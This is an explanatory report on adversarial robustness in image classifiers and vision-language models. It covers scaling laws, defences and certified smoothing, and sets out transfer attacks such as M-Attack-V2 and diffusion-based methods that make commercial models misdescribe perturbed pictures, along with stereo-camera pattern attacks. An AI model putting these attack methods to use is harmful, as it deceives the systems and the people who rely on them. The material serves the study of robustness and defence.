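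The extra pictures don't need human labels. A 2019 method that used unlabelled photographs reached 59.53% robust accuracy. Researchers then trained networks on as many as 50 million pictures made by image generators, and by 2023 this approach had raised robust accuracy to 71%. A generator trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set can't add facts about the world, but it can produce endless variations, so a network has less opportunity to memorise individual pictures.

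### Scaling laws for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how far this can go. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on between 5 million and 100 million generated pictures of varying quality, then fitted the loss to

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of pictures, and the rest are constants. A larger network lowers the first term and more pictures lower the second. E is the loss that remains however large both become, and it is smaller when the generated pictures resemble real ones more closely.

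The fit showed that the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the number of pictures it had trained on. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more pictures with the same compute, raised robust accuracy by about one point, to 71.59%. The largest run used 500 million training samples and reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy.

That run took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train a model to sort tiny pictures into ten classes. A rule of thumb for language models gives about 4 × 10²² for training the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama, at most 40 times as much. Adversarially training a general-purpose model this thoroughly would be extremely expensive.

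According to the fitted law, robust accuracy levels off at about 90%, even with unlimited pictures of perfect quality. Reaching the estimated human level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors current in 2024. This is a billion times the study's largest run, so the estimate depends heavily on the formula. It also assumes one family of networks and one training recipe, and a better method could lower E. Even so, the law is good evidence that the current method won't reach the human level through scale. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, a scaling study by another group, comes to the same conclusion.

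Scale also helps against image changes that aren't optimized to fool the model. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested models on noise, masks, corrupted pictures and changes of style. Ten times more training data reduced the success rate of these attacks by about 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger reduced it by about 13.4%. The result is weak evidence about robust accuracy because the attacks don't search for the worst change.

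### Attacked pictures that no longer fit their labels

To find out why accuracy might level off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked test pictures that fooled their best network. Three members of the team classified these pictures correctly about 64% of the time, while GPT-4 was right 44% of the time. If people classified all the other attacked pictures correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the level at which the scaling law flattens out.

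The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four classifiers named it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, most people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had made the picture look like another class. The rest showed no clear object. Without the invalid pictures, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

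The study is small, and the three people knew what it was about. They also got more than one in ten of the unaltered versions wrong, since CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so the attack accounts for only about six of the 9.5 points that people lost. But the researchers computed the perturbations to fool a network, and perturbations designed to fool people might lower human accuracy further. The 90% figure therefore doesn't measure human robust accuracy, and the match with the scaling law could be a coincidence.

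Because some of the pictures are invalid, a perfect score at 8/255 is still the wrong target, as Gaziv's experiments had suggested for larger photographs. The invalid pictures don't explain all of the networks' errors, though, because the networks remain 17 points behind people on the valid ones.

### The current records

According to Bunzel, the leading networks on RobustBench in July 2026 all had an added step called MeanSparse. The newest entry on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

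| Pictures and budget | Clean accuracy of the leader | Robust accuracy of the leader |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |

On both CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and ImageNet, an attacker can still make the leading model misclassify about a fifth of the images it otherwise gets right. Progress has also slowed. The CIFAR-10 record rose by about 22 points between 2017 and 2020 and about nine between 2020 and 2024.

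Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, start from the idea that non-robust features survive adversarial training in a weaker form. They measure the average μ and standard deviation σ of each internal signal in a trained network over the training pictures. The modified network then replaces any signal within ασ of its average with that average and leaves other signals unchanged. They choose α to raise robust accuracy without harming clean accuracy. This raised the robust accuracy of Bartoldson's network on CIFAR-10 from 73.71% to 75.28%, and that of a previously leading network on ImageNet from 59.56% to 62.12%.

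These gains call for some caution because the step, like rounding a picture, is flat in places and passes back no gradient there. For the same reason, its designers add it only after training. AutoAttack includes one attack that needs no gradient, so the score isn't just an artefact of missing gradients. But an attack that substitutes an approximate gradient for this step, as Athalye and colleagues did for rounding, might remove a gain of one or two points.

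### Robustness to one norm

Each of these records holds for one norm and one budget. A model can be robust to one kind of change and not to another, as two simple hypothetical classifiers for CIFAR-sized pictures show. The first uses a single value, which is 0.25 above mid-grey in one class and 0.25 below it in the other. An L∞ budget of 8/255 can move this value by only 0.031, which is too little to change the answer, but an L2 budget of 0.5 can move it by 0.5 and reverse the answer. The second averages all 3,072 values, which are 0.02 above mid-grey in one class and 0.02 below it in the other. The same L∞ budget can shift this average by 0.031 and reverse the answer, while the L2 budget can shift it by only 0.009.

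The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that adversarially trained networks mainly resist the kind of attack they trained on. Mądry's digit network, trained against L∞-bounded changes, appeared to withstand large L2 changes too. Schott and colleagues showed in 2018 that it was still highly vulnerable to them, and easier to fool than an undefended network when the attacker changed only a few pixels. Training against several norms at once helps, but each added norm requires more computation, and nobody can list every kind of change that leaves a picture's meaning intact.

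### A guarantee from random noise

Robust accuracy under attack is only an upper bound, but randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that no attack can break. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Suppose that the network gives the most common class A with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no perturbation with an L2 length below

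R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function.

The proof works because a small shift in the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies that get the answer A from the rest, and a shift of length r straight towards it lowers p_A to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64, and a shift of that length brings p_A down to exactly 0.5. Ford and colleagues used the same arithmetic to estimate the distance to the nearest error. For a single network, the result is an estimate that depends on the shape of the boundary, but for the averaged answer it is a proven minimum.

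The guarantee covers only small changes to large pictures. An L2 length of 0.64, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 photograph, changes each value by less than half a brightness level. More noise increases the guaranteed radius R but makes the pictures harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues guaranteed the correct answer for 49% of ImageNet pictures at an L2 budget of 0.5.

To cover the usual L∞ budget of 4/255 on ImageNet in this way, R would have to be about 6.1. The defender can only estimate p_A from a sample. Even if the network gives the same answer for all 100,000 noisy copies, the 99.9% confidence bound on p_A limits R to about 3.8σ. The noise would therefore need a standard deviation of 1.6, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, which would obscure the picture. The defence must also run the network thousands of times for each guarantee.

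### Vision-language models and longer reasoning

Many vision-language models read pictures through an existing image encoder such as CLIP, which turns a picture into a list of numbers. Researchers can therefore train just the encoder adversarially and put it back into the larger model. FARE, a method from 2024, trains the encoder to bring its output for an attacked picture closer to its output for the original. Such methods make models harder to fool but noticeably worse on ordinary pictures.

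In *AdPO*, Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this loss with a method that developers use to teach chatbots which of two answers people prefer. During training, an attack moves the encoder's output as far as possible from the original. The model then describes both the clean picture and the attacked one. Training makes the first description more likely for the clean picture and the second less likely for the attacked one. A further step teaches the model to give the clean description when it sees the attacked picture.

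To save compute, they train with a small language model of 450 million parameters, then move the encoder into larger models such as LLaVA. They report better results than earlier methods on both clean and attacked pictures, with almost no loss on clean ones. The training attacks target only the encoder, so the hardest test is an attack on the complete model's answers.

Letting a model reason for longer also uses more compute, but it doesn't require adversarial training. OpenAI researchers reported in January 2025 that more reasoning made o1 models harder to fool with many kinds of attack, though not all. Some of their tests used pictures that other researchers had perturbed in advance using different models. Those tests measured resistance to transfer rather than robust accuracy.

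Reasoning may help a model notice details in a picture that don't fit its initial interpretation. But the reasoning starts from the encoder's output, and if a perturbation has made all of the output for a cat resemble that for a dog, the model has little evidence left with which to correct the mistake. An attacker with full access to the model could also optimise the perturbation to still fool the model after it reasons.

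### How the explanations fit these results

The geometric explanation implies that robustness will be hard to achieve. By Ford's formula, moving the nearest error from a distance of 0.23 to 0.5 requires cutting the error rate in noise of σ = 0.1 from 1% to about one in 3.5 million. Small gains in distance therefore require very large gains in accuracy, which is consistent with the slow progress in the scaling laws. But the formula doesn't rule out such low error rates, so it can't explain a limit at 90%. Salvatore and colleagues add that even the most robust networks have class sets of much higher dimension than natural photographs, and they expect the weakness to last as long as that difference does.

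If superposition is the cause, larger networks should be easier to make robust because they have more room for features. Mądry's small digit networks and the first term of Bartoldson's formula fit this prediction. But size does very little without adversarial training. RobustBench lists an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy, while the same architecture reaches about 60% robust accuracy with adversarial training. This result is also consistent with superposition, since Elhage and colleagues had expected features to overlap even with unlimited data.

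The non-robust feature view led to the most specific predictions, and all three have held so far. They were that ordinary training on more data wouldn't remove the weakness, that adversarial training would help but lower clean accuracy, and that adversarial training would need more data. CLIP, for example, was trained on a vast collection of captioned pictures and is still easy to fool. As training sets have grown, adversarial training has lowered clean accuracy less, which suggests that networks can replace many of the faint patterns with more robust ones if they see enough examples.

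None of the three explains how people become robust without adversarial training. If the answer lay in the way people see, models that resemble human vision more closely should be harder to fool. Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 models and found only a weak overall correlation between resemblance to human vision and robustness. The robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested still sort pictures differently from people.

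## Whether invisible perturbations matter for systems in use

Adversarial training makes networks harder to fool, but attackers can still make the best of them misread many pictures. Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. Some point to attacks that make the newest commercial vision-language models describe a picture as something else entirely. Others reply that people trying to get past an image classifier usually have easier methods and rarely need an invisible change.

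### Attackers with easier options

Justin Gilmer and Ryan Adams wrote *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) with colleagues including Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced the one-step attack. They looked for a realistic situation in which an attacker would need an undetectable change, and found no convincing one. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Someone who streams a pirated film past a copyright filter has to keep it watchable, but viewers will put up with obvious changes.

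Attackers can often choose any picture, so they don't need to compute a perturbation. If a classifier gets 1% of ordinary pictures wrong, an attacker who tries 300 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) supported the objection with evidence from industry in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. One of their three case studies examined phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector based on image recognition. The attackers had used simple tricks such as blurring, stretching or cropping company logos. The paper urges researchers to state what an attack would cost and compare it with cheaper ways of reaching the same goal.

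This evidence covers only attacks that somebody noticed, and a successful invisible attack leaves little to notice. Perturbations also now take little computing time. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a light version of the attack took about 24 seconds per picture on a single gaming graphics card. That speed removes one reason for attackers to avoid gradients, but it doesn't give them a reason to want invisibility.

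### Models with public weights

An attacker who has a model's weights can run projected gradient descent on it directly. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos did this in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) to LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, two vision-language models with public weights. They ran untargeted attacks with several limits on how much the image could change, and asked the models questions from VQA v2, a standard set of questions about photographs. The usual VQA v2 score gives full marks to an answer that at least three of ten people gave.

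The attacks lowered the accuracy of both LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision. Llama started with lower accuracy but lost less, most clearly at the larger perturbation budgets. Fox and colleagues conclude that good benchmark results don't guarantee robustness. That is reasonable, but Llama's smaller drop is weak evidence that it is the more robust model. A model that answers fewer questions correctly has fewer correct answers to lose, and the same attack may work better on one design than the other. LLaVA feeds the image encoder's output to the language model along with the text, whereas Llama 3.2 Vision takes it in through separate layers.

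Attacks on open models can also affect products whose makers don't disclose the underlying model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) shows a perturbed photograph of a military tank that a model describes as an ambulance. The paper argues that an attacker can prepare such a picture on an open model and use it against any system that relies on the same model or image encoder. The attacker then has white-box access to the shared model or encoder, even if the rest of the system is hidden.

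### Reaching a closed model through open encoders

Outsiders can't compute gradients on the closed models of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. But vision-language models process images with an image encoder, and many encoders are freely available. Networks trained on similar images tend to rely on similar patterns, so a perturbation that fools several open encoders may also fool a closed one.

The attacker chooses a source picture, such as a dog, and a target picture, such as a boat. Each open encoder E_i turns a picture into an embedding. The attack searches for the perturbation δ within the budget that maximises

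average over i of sim( E_i(x_source + δ), E_i(x_target) )

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The attacker does not use the closed model until submitting the finished picture to it.

At first, these attacks worked much better on open models than on commercial ones. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) found that failed perturbations resembled evenly spread noise, with no clear detail from the target picture, and that commercial models ignored or misinterpreted them. The paper's attack, M-Attack, matches random crops of the altered picture to random crops of the target, so that the perturbation picks up local detail.

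Zhao and colleagues, from the same group, found that M-Attack wastes much of its effort. Two crops that overlap heavily should give similar gradients, but in vision transformers the gradients were almost unrelated. Their patches lie on a fixed grid, so moving the crop by a few pixels changes what each patch contains. The improved attack, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients from ten crops at each step. If the gradient from a single crop has variance σ², and the crop-specific parts of two gradients have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of an average over K crops is at most

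σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) × ρσ²

With K = 10 and ρ = 0.1, this is 0.19σ², so most of the crop-specific noise disappears. The attack also aims at two more images similar to the target, which makes its goal more stable.

Another kind of attack uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. In *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Yao, Zhu and Zhang (2026) gradually blend the target's content into the source picture as the model removes noise, adding cues from the source to keep the result looking like the original. They report that the attack works on GPT-5, Grok-4 and adversarially trained models, and that it transfers better and leaves fewer visible traces than earlier methods. Such an attack need not stay within a fixed L∞ budget, so it is hard to compare with the others.

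### Success rates on recent models

Zhao and colleagues released their study in February 2026 and later added newer models. With pixel changes capped at 16/255, M-Attack-V2 made GPT-5 describe the target picture in 96% to 100% of 100 tests, depending on how long the model reasoned. It succeeded in 97% of tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 67% on Claude 3.7. The attack worked less often on OpenAI's newer models, with 60% for GPT-6 Astra and 61% for GPT-6.1 Sol, but more often on Anthropic's newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, with 97%. A different model judged whether the older attacks succeeded, and the companies keep their encoders secret, so outsiders can't say what caused either change.

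Two other groups tested recent commercial models. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, matched small parts of the two pictures as well as the whole, and varied the brightness and colour balance while computing the perturbation. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, trained a network to produce a good starting perturbation in a few passes, which an ordinary gradient attack then improved. The table gives the success rates of each group's own attack at 16/255. A judging model scored the similarity of two descriptions from 0 to 1, and each group chose the score that counted as a success.

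| Model | Group | Pairs of pictures | Score needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Zhao and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.3 | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Zhao and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.3 | 52% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Shahgir and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.5 | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jia and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.5 | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Zhao and colleagues | 100 | 0.3 | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Shahgir and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.5 | 72.1% |
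| Claude Opus 5 | Jia and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.5 | 75.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Shahgir and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.5 | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Zhao and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.3 | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | Zhao and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.3 | 97% |

Several of these models were among their makers' newest in the autumn of 2026, so the weakness clearly carries over to recent models. The exact success rates are much less certain. Zhao and colleagues report rates of 58%, 72% and 76% on GPT-6 Luna, a sister model, in different experiments with the same stated settings. With only 100 pairs, a ten-point difference between attacks is weak evidence that one works better. Success rates also depend on the kind of picture. Shahgir's attack succeeded on GPT-6.1 Sol only 17.3% of the time on ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in unusual positions.

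More reasoning did not help much. OpenAI's o3 model, which can zoom in on parts of a picture while it reasons, described the attacker's target in 98% of tests. In some cases it noted suspicious marks in the picture but still gave an answer close to the target. In OpenAI's own 2025 tests, longer reasoning did make o1 models harder to fool, but those tests used older, weaker perturbations.

Routine JPEG compression didn't stop the attacks either, lowering the average success rate of Jia's attack on six commercial models only from 85.5% to 80.3%. Cleaning the pictures with a diffusion model worked much better. Zhao and colleagues report that a heavy setting cut M-Attack-V2's success rate to between 6% and 8% on three older models, although it came close to redrawing the picture.

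### How visible the changes are

These studies usually let each pixel value change by up to 16/255, four times the standard L∞ limit for ImageNet. On a 224 × 224 photograph, a typical M-Attack-V2 perturbation has an L2 length of about 17. In Gaziv's experiments, perturbations with a length of about 9 sometimes changed people's answers, but only when they came from an adversarially trained network.

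Zhao and colleagues showed people 50 pictures, half of them altered, and asked them to mark each as altered or clean. At 16/255, people identified 42% of the altered pictures and wrongly marked 2% of the clean ones. At 8/255, they identified 27.4% and wrongly marked 6.9%. People missed most of the altered pictures even though they were looking for changes. They never saw an original next to its altered version, which would have made the task easier.

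In another test, ten people saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks. All of them were altered, but the researchers told the participants that half were and asked them to pick those 20. People picked 32% of the M-Attack-V2 pictures and 84% of those from an older attack. Because everyone had to pick half, the four rates must average 50%, so the 32% shows only how M-Attack-V2 compares with the other three attacks. Two of those were easier to see, while people picked pictures from the original M-Attack about as often, at 30%.

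With smaller budgets, the attacks succeed less often. The table gives M-Attack-V2's success rates on 100 pairs of pictures.

| Model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |

Shahgir and colleagues found a steeper fall in success rate on six open models, where one of the strongest existing attacks succeeded 61.6% of the time at 16/255 and 22.5% at 8/255. Most attempts on the leading models therefore fail at the standard ImageNet perturbation limit, except on Grok 4.7. The highest success rates depend on changes that an attentive person can often see.

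### Who decides that a model misread a picture

A classifier has misread a picture if it gives the wrong label, but a vision-language model answers in sentences, so researchers must decide how wrong a description has to be to count as a misreading. All three groups used a language model to judge this. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the models they attacked, though as a judge it only compared texts.

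The success rate depends heavily on the threshold. Jia and colleagues also tested M-Attack-V2 and found a success rate of 32.3% on GPT-5.6 Sol, counting scores of at least 0.5 as successes. The average score was 0.326, so a threshold of 0.3 would probably have given a much higher rate. But a threshold of 0.3 doesn't guarantee a high rate, since one older attack succeeded at that threshold on only 1% to 4% of Zhao's 1,000 pairs, depending on the model attacked and the encoder used.

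Zhao and colleagues also counted how many keywords, chosen by people to describe the target picture, appeared in each answer. GPT-6 Astra's answers matched at least a quarter of the keywords in 69% of tests, at least half in 50%, and all of them in 20%. Even attacks that almost never succeeded matched at least a quarter about 14% of the time, since unrelated pictures can share a word or two. The success rate for the same set of answers can therefore be 20%, 50%, 60% or 69%, depending on the rule for counting a success.

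In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that general-purpose models have made adversarial problems less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. Robustness to small image perturbations was a narrow, precisely defined problem, and ten years of work still haven't solved it. The automatic judges used in evaluations make errors of their own. Providers change or withdraw closed models, so other researchers often can't repeat a test. Rando's group warns that another decade of research may bring little real progress.

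A high success rate can also be a poor measure of harm. Zhao and colleagues attacked chest X-rays and satellite photographs, with success rates from 73% to 97% on three older models. But the target images were ordinary photographs, and any doctor would notice at once if a model described a chest X-ray as an everyday scene. A dangerous attack would make a diseased lung look healthy, which these tests didn't attempt. The tests also used a narrow task, mostly asking for a short description of one small picture.

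### Cameras, distance and light

In all of these attacks, the model receives the attacker's file directly. If the attacker has to change a real object instead, the model receives a camera image of it, and the camera rarely preserves small changes to pixel values.

Suppose an attacker prints a perturbation on a sign 75 centimetres wide, as a grid of 224 × 224 squares. In a 1,920-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 60° field of view, the sign is about 125 pixels wide from 10 metres and about 25 pixels wide from 50 metres. At 50 metres, each camera pixel therefore averages about 80 printed squares. If each square is randomly 16 levels lighter or darker than the sign, these averages typically differ from the sign's original values by less than 2 levels.

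The viewing angle and the light weaken the pattern further. From 60° to one side, the sign looks half as wide. In dim light, the difference between lighter and darker squares shrinks, and when the camera brightens the picture it also amplifies its own noise. Printers can't reproduce every colour exactly. An attacker can compute a pattern that works on average over many distances, angles and light levels, as Athalye and colleagues did for random transformations, but only broad, strong patterns hold up under all these conditions, and people can see them.

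Demonstrations on real objects mostly use visible patterns. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a road-sign classifier read it as a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. People could see the stickers but might have taken them for vandalism.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports a recent example that doesn't require a faint pattern at all. Sara Rampazzi's team, working with two Japanese universities, studied stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing the views of two cameras side by side. The distance is

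Z = f × B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras, and d is how far the object shifts between the two views. To find d, the software has to match each point in one view to the same point in the other. Repeated stripes make this hard, because every stripe looks like its neighbour.

For example, with f = 1,000 pixels and B = 0.2 metres, a car 10 metres away shifts by 20 pixels. If stripes on its back repeat every 5 pixels in the image, the software may match a stripe to the one next to it, find a shift of 25 pixels, and place that part of the car at 8 metres. An error in the other direction would give a shift of 15 pixels and place it at 13.3 metres.

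Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the car behind underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and a small, well-placed pattern could be enough to cause the error. They tested this in simulations and with a real vehicle at a controlled site, so the results don't show how often it would happen on public roads. The team is due to present the study at a security conference in November 2026.

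Rampazzi points out that a striped fence can cause the same error without any attacker. The cause also differs from that of an adversarial image. Conventional matching software fails too, so a more robust network would not be enough. The team's defences deal with the matching itself. For conventional software, the team added a check that recognises repeated patterns and stops the program from choosing the wrong distance. The team also modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns.

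### Who gains from invisibility

Invisible perturbations are most useful to an attacker when people see the picture but not the model's output. A user who sees both will notice if an assistant describes a photograph of a dog as a boat, even if the perturbation is invisible. If nobody looks at the picture, the attacker has no need to hide the change. On an online marketplace, however, buyers might see a normal photograph of a banned product while the automatic filter classifies it as something harmless. Even there, a visible change may be enough, as it was for the phishing pages.

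Faint perturbations are most clearly useful to people who want to stop machines from using or interpreting images. Shahgir and colleagues list three such uses: making CAPTCHAs harder for bots, hiding faces from recognition software, and keeping pictures out of AI training. Faintness is useful here because the person who adds the perturbation wants other people to see the picture normally.

A modest success rate can also be enough for this purpose. Suppose a puzzle shows nine pictures, and each perturbation has an independent 37% chance of fooling the model, about the rate Shahgir and colleagues found for GPT-6.1 Sol. The model would then read all nine correctly only 1.6% of the time. By contrast, 37% would be a poor chance for an attacker who needs one particular picture to work. A bot could clean the pictures first, as imitators did with protected paintings. But unlike an artist, a puzzle's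 owner can replace the pictures when a new model or cleaning method appears.
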